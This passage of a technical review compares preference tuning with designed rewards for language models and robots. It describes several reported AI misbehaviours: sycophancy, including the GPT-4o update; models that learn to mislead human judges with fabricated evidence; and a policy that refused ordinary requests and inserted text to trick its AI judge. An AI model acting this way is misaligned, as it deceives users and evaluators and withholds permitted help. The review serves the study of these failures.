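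The shaping theorem doesn't prevent this, because the advantage scores an action by where it used to lead. If the designer knew the true reward and computed r + V*(s′) − V*(s) from the state the agent actually reaches, the bonuses would still cancel in the new corridor, even with the old V*. But she can't recover that formula from the advantage alone. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all the designer's data could have been computed from Q-values, as the advantage can, it puts essentially no constraint on the learned reward wherever the effects of actions have changed.

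This change doesn't affect a language model writing a single answer, because adding a token always has the same effect on the text. But in a conversation, the next state depends on how the user replies, so a score learned with one group of users may be wrong for another.

### Which tokens earned the score

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated it with each token as an action and the text so far as the state. They found that

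$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where V* now takes the KL penalty into account. Each token's log-ratio is therefore a reward shaped with V*, much like the function in Knox and colleagues' analysis. Over a complete answer, the V* terms cancel except for the one at the prompt, which both answers share. DPO can therefore represent any reward for individual tokens, up to shaping, provided that the compared answers begin with the same prompt and run to the end.

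For the same reason, comparisons of whole answers can't show which token deserved the credit. Moving some reward from one token to another doesn't change any predicted preference if every answer keeps the same total reward. DPO's log-ratios are one way to divide the credit among tokens, and they may still be informative because the model has seen similar phrases in many different answers.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. In a model trained with DPO, both errors stood out in the token scores, while the scores for the other words changed little. They present this as a qualitative sign, and it doesn't measure how often the scores identify errors correctly.

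The analysis also helps explain why preferred answers can become less likely during DPO. Once the policy has changed, the average log-ratio over answers that the reference model would write is always negative. In the example with two summaries, it is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.7, or −0.1. Developers often make the reference model by running SFT on the preferred answers. The average is then taken over those answers, so their average log-ratio has to fall.

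#### Spreading a reward model's score

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes the single score that a reward model normally gives at the end of an answer and divides it among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. These weights measure how much each token feeds into the computation of the score. If an answer scores 2.0 and its four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, they receive 0.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2.

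Chan and colleagues prove that spreading an answer's score over its tokens preserves the best policies by writing it as potential-based shaping. Their potential depends on the finished answer's score and weights, so it isn't strictly a function of the text so far. The conclusion still holds, because the token rewards add up to the original score and every answer therefore has the same return as before. PPO can use these intermediate rewards, but GRPO would not benefit from them because it gives every token in an answer the same credit.

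They compared three ways of delivering the score with PPO, and report the average reward during training:

| Task | Score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the score evenly produced most of the gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from earlier rewards, whichever tokens receive them. An automatic judge preferred the answers of the dialogue model trained with attention-based rewards to those of the ordinary RLHF model 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues don't report the same comparison for a model trained with evenly spread rewards.

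Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the answer's score. If a mostly bad summary scores −1, its one accurate sentence is penalised too. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance and divides the score among pieces of text according to how much each adds to it. *AttnSR* (2026), a method for agents that work through many steps, keeps attention but adds its step rewards to the full outcome reward. The step rewards are positive if the attempt did better than a running average and negative if it did worse, and their size also depends on a confidence score. Two equally successful attempts can therefore earn different totals, so the guarantee that the best policies stay the same no longer applies.

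## How preference tuning goes wrong

The results on what comparisons can reveal assume that judges' mistakes are random. Real judges make some mistakes consistently, such as favouring answers that agree with them. A reward model learns these preferences along with the useful ones and adds errors of its own. The policy then learns to write whatever scores well, including answers that score well because of these errors.

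### Biased judgements

Suppose a user states a false belief and asks what the assistant thinks. One answer agrees with her and another politely corrects her. If judges choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores it higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. That looks harmless. But if a share p of judges prefers one answer to another, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by

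$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the factor is 7.4, so a model that agreed with the user 30% of the time before training would agree 76% of the time afterwards. With β at 1, it would agree only 34% of the time.

Telling people what they want to hear in this way is called sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which annotators sometimes preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones. The paper explains that agreement with the user often accompanies quality, so the reward model learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality. It also argues that no amount of preference data can fix this. That claim seems too strong, because annotators who know the right answer would choose differently. But more comparisons from the same annotators are unlikely to help.

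*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the earlier evidence is mostly observational. Some kinds of sycophancy increase after RLHF, but the studies don't establish how much of the increase comes from the reward model and how much from the training algorithm. A designer can measure sycophancy by asking the model each question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and counting how often its position changes.

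#### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early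 assessment, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so a bias towards agreeable answers would raise both the reward and the trial results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead because users had reacted well. It has since promised to add such tests, and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

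In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who rates an answer immediately can't yet know whether the advice was good.

#### Length and style

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so judges tend to prefer them, and a reward model may learn that longer is better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the policy then writes longer answers than any in the comparisons, and the reward model keeps raising their scores after the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

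A designer can check whether higher scores come mostly from longer answers by plotting average length against score during training, and by comparing the new model with the old one on answers of similar length. If the new model's advantage disappears in that comparison, it came mostly from length. Some benchmarks use a statistical adjustment called style control to account for length and for formatting such as headings and bullet points.

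Correcting for length during training is less reliable, and length is only one of the features that a policy can exaggerate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) added a length correction to DPO. This changed how much the model improved for a given KL distance, but the model still got worse when trained too far, possibly more than it did without the correction.

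#### Disagreement between judges

Random labeling errors do less damage than one might expect, because they tend to average out. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on comparisons in which about a third of the labels differed from those of an error-free judge. The results still improved with more data in roughly the same pattern.

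Preference tuning can favor the majority's taste out of proportion to its share of readers. Suppose 60% of readers always prefer plain summaries and 40% always prefer lively ones. If a model starts by writing both equally often, the best policy with β at 0.1 writes plain summaries 98% of the time. The minority almost never gets the summary it wants, even though no reader has made a mistake.

A reward model can't distinguish a group in which 60% of readers always choose plain summaries from one in which every reader chooses them 60% of the time. The designer can check which is true by showing the same pairs to the same readers again. If readers repeat their own choices but disagree with one another, their preferences really do differ, and the designer has to decide whose preference should count or let users choose.

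#### Answers that persuade without being right

Judges may also approve a wrong answer because they can't find the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more common. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers trained models of 7 billion parameters with PPO, then asked people to judge answers to 250 questions per task without telling them which model had written each answer. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about passages, with three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per question, and could run their own tests.

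Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the passages, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people checked code. RLHF raised human approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training:

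| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the programs the models wrote after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change. On the passages, the trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, their wrong answers misled people far less often.

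In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for Wen and colleagues' paper. The reward models for the passage task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy saw such a short extract that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. In the programming task, about a third of the prompts were cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, but their paper doesn't mention it.

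Chandna and colleagues reran the passage task with the general reward model, a newer policy model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and higher reward no longer came with less correct answers. They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human study. The original experiment therefore shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers.

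A designer can test whether preference tuning is making a model more persuasive instead of more accurate by having experts check a sample of its answers, with more time than the ordinary judges get. If the ordinary judges' approval rises during training but the experts find no improvement, the model is probably becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

### Errors in the reward model

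Even if the judges were always right, the reward model would still make errors, and training would favor answers that it scores too highly. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and the two vary by the same amount. Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. An answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average, so quality still rises with the score.

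The reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those the judges compared. Once the policy writes such answers, further training can raise the score while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Unfamiliar prompts can cause the same problem. For example, a reward model trained on summaries of news reports may score summaries of legal contracts inaccurately. It may be better not to use the reward model for some prompts, such as those with an exact answer.

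#### Where quality peaks

Measuring over-optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as true quality and used it to label comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the original one.

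For reinforcement learning, true quality followed

$$R = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here R is the improvement over the starting model, d measures how far the policy has moved from it, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks where the slope, a − b log d − b, is zero:

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

With illustrative values of 1 for a and 0.5 for b, d* is e, or 2.7, which corresponds to a KL distance of 7.4:

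| KL distance | True improvement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 0.62 |
| 55 | 0 |

The reward model's score eventually rises roughly in proportion to d. Between the peak in true quality and a KL distance of 36, the score would therefore more than double while true quality fell by more than half. A designer who watched only the score would think training was going very well. However, true quality is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping a little early sacrifices little of it.

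For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, Gao and colleagues found a similar formula, R = d(a − bd), with its own constants. They chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a lower b, which makes the peak later and higher. In the example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL distance of 20 and raises the improvement from 1.36 to 1.79. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve quality at a given KL distance.

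DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to decline before the model has seen all its training data once.

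#### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

Collecting fresh comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps keep the reward model reliable. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·log k to true quality. In the example, covering a KL distance of 16 in one round yields an improvement of 1.23, while four rounds would yield 4. This assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds, which seems optimistic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each further round helped less.

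Fresh comparisons also can't correct the judges' biases. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for GPT-4o came from current users, and they may have made its sycophancy worse.

Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons M. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where K is the KL distance the designer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3, so they justify only a small increase in the distance. To test the effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement closely followed the square root of log M, though log M itself fitted almost as well. They selected or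 reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs testing in real training runs and with human judges.

Another remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. If they disagree about an answer, its score is probably unreliable, so the designer can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists ensembles as a practical defence against over-optimisation, citing experiments from 2023 and 2024. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, such as a preference for length learned from the same judges. Designers can also bound the reward model's score.

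#### Larger judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied over-optimisation with AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, then used GRPO to train three policies against these judges. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept falling. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they had dropped badly for every policy by the end of training. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented this, although the rubrics made the judge agree with gpt-oss-120b more often.

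Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also found, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, that larger judges help. They trained story-writing policies with online DPO and rated them using a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, results kept improving as the judge used in training grew to 14 billion parameters, at least for judges that gave only a verdict. This is a reason to use a judge larger than the policy. But these experiments and those of Gao and colleagues use a model to measure true quality, so they miss any flaw that this model shares with the judge used in training.

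### A policy fitted to its judge

Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand that Christiano and colleagues trained from human feedback. It learned only to appear to grasp a ball, and it looked successful in the video the judges saw. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem in code. After RLHF, some of the model's wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, so the evaluators depended more on their tests.

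A policy can learn to fool its judge even when the judge reasons before it gives a score. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with such judges earned higher and higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, which had not judged them during training. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the best-scoring policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The trick also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. There, the 8-billion-parameter policy beat a much stronger model's answers about 90% of the time on creative writing.

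Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not stop it. Style control didn't help much either. With it on, a similarly trained policy, whose judge compared pairs of answers, still scored about as well as OpenAI's o3. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore poor evidence of quality. Someone has to read the answers, and in this case reading even a few would have revealed the problem.

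Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges on a fixed set of story pairs, but the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight settings. An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82%. When choosing a judge, designers should therefore train a policy with it as well as measure its accuracy on existing pairs.

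The apparent conflict between the two experiments may come from how the researchers trained their reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Their judges trained only by reinforcement learning, like Raychev and colleagues', also led to reward hacking. The advantage of verdict-only judges may also depend on the rating model. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the verdict-only side 42 times, close to an even split.

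Giving the judge more information may help more than giving it more time to reason. Chandna and colleagues also ran their newer model with the original restrictions on the passage, and its accuracy stayed close to guessing. Accuracy reached 72% only when the policy and the reward model both had the full text. This doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better-informed judge, but no judge could have rewarded correct answers reliably without the passage. A judge could similarly get more information about a robot hand from a second camera, or about a program from more tests.

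#### Lost variety

A judge that sees one or two answers at a time can't detect that the last hundred began the same way. Only the KL penalty therefore counts against repeating whatever scores best. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, which used a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy had the same opening line. The matching policy trained with a reasoning judge repeated itself less but earned a lower rating.

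A designer can detect this by sampling many answers, both to the same prompt and to different ones, and counting repeated openings and phrases. The simplest remedy is a larger β. In the example with plain and lively summaries, the best policy writes plain ones 98% of the time with β at 0.1, but only 60% with β at 1, which matches the readers' split. But a larger β also limits improvement. In a separate set of runs by Raychev and colleagues, the policy's rating peaked at about 380 with β at 0.1 and about 1,120 with β at 0.002.

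## Experiments that compare the two methods

To find out whether a designed reward or preferences work better on a task, a researcher would train the same starting model twice, changing only the source of the reward. She would then score both policies with a measure that resembles neither reward. Few experiments do all of this. Reports on full training pipelines rarely help, because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. An independent measure is especially hard to find, since most measures are either designed rewards or somebody's preferences.

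### Robots and games

Benchmarks in simulated control come with a designed reward. A researcher can hide this reward from the learner, train it on comparisons between clips of its behavior instead, and then use the reward to score the result. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They trained some policies on the designed reward, some on human comparisons, and some on synthetic comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher designed reward.

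On the robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better. A human comparison was worth between half a synthetic one and a whole one, depending on the task. The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game:

| Game | Result of training on comparisons |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close to the true reward with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
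| Seaquest | Came close with synthetic comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Came close with synthetic comparisons, but never passed the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially, but never matched the true reward with synthetic comparisons |
| Enduro | Beat the true reward with human comparisons |

In the racing game Enduro, the learner has to pass other cars, which it rarely does by chance. The judges favoured clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, so the learned reward guided the policy before its first success. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues asked the judges to prefer clips in which Ant, a four-legged robot, stood upright, and the human comparisons then worked much better than the synthetic ones. The true reward also contained a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

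In both cases, people seem to have supplied good shaping. Christiano and colleagues suggest that shaping also explains the small advantage of 1,400 synthetic comparisons, because the fitted reward gave credit to behaviour that usually came before high reward. The Enduro result also depends on the learner. DQN, a different algorithm, did about as well when trained on the true reward as the policy trained on human comparisons.

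These results probably understate what comparisons can do, because the rival policies trained on the same hidden reward that measured success. However, Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalties for large torques from the robotics rewards, because a judge can't see torque in a video. That change favored comparisons by leaving out a part of the goal that people could not have taught. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, and on two of the robotics tasks the judge was one of the researchers.

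#### A language model as the judge

In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the human judges with GPT-5-mini. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to move at commanded speeds over flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. The designed reward was an expert's weighted sum of ten terms, including ones for speed, tilt, torque and collisions. The learned reward came from 500 pairs of trajectories. For each pair, GPT-5-mini judged separately which robot followed the commanded speed better, which was more stable, and which moved more smoothly. The reward model learned a score for each of these three criteria, and a weighted sum of the scores gave the overall score σ(s) of a state.

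On all four terrains, the policies trained on preferences followed the commanded speed about as well as those trained on the expert's reward, and better on some. Chen and colleagues present these results as learning curves averaged over five runs, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

Asking GPT-5-mini separate questions about speed, stability and smoothness made its judgements more accurate. When it gave a single overall verdict, it agreed with the expert reward's ranking 63% of the time. With a separate prompt for each question and a majority vote over repeated answers, it agreed with the matching part of the expert reward 88% of the time on speed, 76% on stability and 98% on smoothness. LAPP, an earlier method that relies on one overall verdict, normally also uses a designed reward. When Chen and colleagues removed that reward, LAPP failed to produce useful policies.

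Shaping helped too. The policy's reward was the change in score from one state to the next, which splits into two parts:

$$\sigma(s') - \sigma(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\sigma(s') + [\gamma\,\sigma(s') - \sigma(s)]$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping, with the learned score as the potential. The other part is the score multiplied by a small constant. In an episode that never ends, the best policies are therefore the same as if the score were the reward. But when Chen and colleagues used the score directly as the reward, the robot learned more slowly and ended up performing much worse on every terrain.

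Preferences did not clearly make reward design unnecessary here. Chen and colleagues chose the three criteria, described them in some detail, and set their weights by hand, giving smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles than on flat ground and hills. Their main measure covers only speed, but the expert's reward also discourages high torque and abrupt joint movements. A policy could therefore match the expert on speed and still strain the motors more. All the tests were in simulation.

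Chen and colleagues also had a language model write a reward program from the same descriptions, and policies trained on it levelled off at lower performance. But the researchers don't describe any search for a good program like the ones carried out by the methods in the BIRD benchmark.

#### Choosing a gait from a few examples

Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, compared the two approaches when only a few judgements are available. They first trained one policy that could walk in many styles. Five numbers, for speed, body pitch and each of three gaits, select the style and define its reward. An expert then chose target values for moods such as "happy" and "scared", and the researchers used each method to try to recover them.

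When GPT-4 wrote the numbers directly from a description of the mood and a few examples, the mean squared error was 0.821. Learning from rankings of a few randomly chosen gaits reduced the error to 0.455. Having GPT-4 propose the gaits and then using rankings to refine the choice reduced it to 0.223.

All three methods used the same trained policy, so differences in reinforcement learning can't explain the result. However, the rankings came from a program that knew the target, while GPT-4 had to guess what the expert meant by a happy walk. A real user's rankings would be less consistent. The experiment shows how much information a few accurate rankings can add to a verbal description, but it probably exaggerates the advantage of rankings.

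### Early comparisons in language models

One of the first comparisons between a formula and a learned reward for language models was in summarisation. The formula, ROUGE, scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues had a model write many summaries of each text, then used either ROUGE or a reward model to pick one. As the number of candidates grew, people's ratings peaked sooner and at a much lower level for summaries picked by ROUGE than for those picked by the reward model.

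ROUGE measures the wrong thing, because a summary can share many words with a good one and still be misleading. The test favoured the reward model, which had learned from the same kind of human judgements that decided the result. But summaries are written for people to read, so human judgement is a reasonable measure. The experiment selected among finished summaries and did not train a policy on ROUGE.

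Rules did better than human comparisons in a later experiment on safety. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wrote short statements about how a model should respond to different kinds of request, for example that a refusal should not be judgemental. A language model checked responses against each statement, and the results contributed to the reward. The resulting policy scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a policy trained on human safety comparisons.

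OpenAI already had a detailed written policy on when and how to refuse. Human judges have to learn such a policy and apply it consistently, and the reward model then has to infer it from their choices. Writing the rules into the reward avoids both steps. But the evaluation was also based on the written policy, so the experiment shows that models trained with rules follow a policy more faithfully, not that users would prefer them. Both models also used a reward model trained on preferences for general helpfulness, so the experiment compares the two methods only for the safety part of the reward.

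### Checklists against reward models

Checklists extend this idea to ordinary requests. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues had a language model turn each instruction into a list of requirements. An AI judge and, where possible, a program scored answers against the list, and the researchers used the scores to choose pairs of answers for DPO.

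They compared this with DPO on pairs chosen by existing reward models. Every version started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the scores as Xu and colleagues reprint them:

| Source of the pairs | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard (style-controlled) | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
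| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| AI judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |

IFEval tests requirements that a program can check, such as length and format. Training with checklists improved the model's score on it, while all the other sources made it slightly worse. Checklists also scored highest on InfoBench, which grades answers against a list of requirements. But the Skywork reward model did better than checklists on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a language model compares whole answers. The paper's title therefore holds for following explicit instructions, but not for the overall impression an answer makes.

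The evaluation method may explain much of this pattern, because a benchmark made of requirements resembles a checklist, and an AI judge that picks the better of two answers resembles a reward model. Some of the differences are also too small to rely on. Xu and colleagues list a second, lower pair of InfoBench scores, apparently from repeating the evaluation, with 81.5 for checklists and 76.0 for the starting model. The improvement over the starting model hardly changes, but the 0.6-point gap between checklists (84.1) and ArmoRM (83.5) is smaller than the 2.6-point difference between the two checklist scores.

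### A checker, a reward model and a trained judge

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, compared RLVR and RLHF more directly. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on 3,000 mathematics problems and varied the source of the reward. One version used a rule-based checker that compared the final answer with the known solution, another used a reward model trained on preferences, and a third used a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasoned about the answer before marking it.

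They ran the experiment twice, once with problems whose answers the checker could handle reliably and once with problems whose answers it could not, such as complicated expressions. The table shows the average score on five mathematics competitions:

| Reward | Uses the known solution | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 35.2 | 35.2 |
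| Skywork reward model | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Rule-based checker | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Trained judge | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Trained judge | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |

With easy-to-check problems, the checker beat the reward model by 2.3 points. With hard-to-check problems, the two tied and barely improved on the starting model. The 2.3-point lead may be an underestimate. Scores on one of the five competitions often fall on round fractions, as if the model had tried each problem once, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe averages over 16 attempts. Without that competition, the checker leads by 4.5 points, and the reward model's gain over the starting model almost disappears.

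The checker probably did badly on the hard-to-check problems because it rejected correct answers written in a different form. A separate experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems whose answers were objects such as matrices and piecewise functions. Training with the rule-based checker raised the model's average score across several benchmarks from 13.3 to 16.3. Training with a 120-billion-parameter model that compared the answers with the solutions raised it from 13.3 to 31.8.

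A small model trained specifically to compare answers lowered the score to 9.5, even though it had agreed with human graders on 83% of a set of disputed cases. A "verifiable" reward can therefore still work poorly, because the result depends on the checker's errors on the answers that training produces.

#### What the judge's advantage consists of

The trained judge produced the best policies on both kinds of problem. The judge is a learned reward trained to recognise correct answers, so this result doesn't clearly favour either preferences or verifiable rewards. The judge also had advantages that the reward models lacked.

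The judge was about four times as large as the reward models, but size alone doesn't explain the result. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers to the hard-to-check problems, the policy reached 38.8, while the best of three reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 36.1. One of the reward models, trained for general use, lowered the policy's score to 29.8. A general Llama model with 8 billion parameters did no better as a judge than the reward models. The judge's skill at mathematics and whether it reasons before scoring seem to matter more than its size.

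The judge was also trained on 18,774 of the policy's own answers, written by Qwen3-1.7B and marked by a model with 120 billion parameters. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same judge on answers from other models, the policy reached only 40.4 or 41.1. With an untrained judge of the same size, it reached 41.9. The reward models were existing ones, not adapted to this policy, so part of their disadvantage may come from scoring unfamiliar answers. A fair test would train a reward model on the same 18,774 marked answers.

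#### Open-ended requests

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 prompts from ordinary conversations, where no program could check the answers. They compared existing reward models with Qwen3-1.7B judging its own answers. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on its own judgments had a length-controlled win rate of 43.9%, compared with 43.0% for the model trained with the Skywork reward model and 37.5% for the starting model.

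But the self-judge made 56 judgements per prompt, because the policy wrote eight answers and the judge compared every pair in both orders. A reward model only has to score each answer once. When the judge also scored each answer once, the policy's win rate fell to 40.1%, below that of the policy trained with Skywork, so the self-judge's small lead seems to depend on the extra comparisons. A language model also decided the benchmark results, so they might reflect preferences that the two models share.

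### Does RLVR weaken refusals?

Training on one signal might damage what a model learned from the other. For example, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests often comes partly from preference tuning, and later training on mathematics might weaken it. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave five sets of harmful requests to six models trained with RLVR and two trained with SFT, and compared each with its starting model. Two automatic classifiers judged the answers.

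Averaged over all models and requests, one classifier found that the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 25 after SFT. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves safety. However, the average combines very different starting models. On the largest set of 1,000 requests, that classifier gives these shares of harmful answers:

| Starting model | Before | After RLVR | After SFT |
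|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% (two models) | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (mathematics), 14.9% (code) | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% and 50.3% (two models) |

The improvement comes mainly from a model that rarely refused before RLVR. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model had refused much more often, and its rate of harmful answers rose by more than half after RLVR, well beyond sampling error. Its results on the four smaller sets changed little. RLVR still did much less damage than SFT from the same starting point, but the SFT models trained on different data, so the type of training may not explain the whole gap.

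Cho and colleagues support their conclusion with a proof. Let s be the probability that a given kind of answer is safe and g the probability that it earns the reward. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy weights each kind of answer by w = exp(g/β), so the average safety changes by

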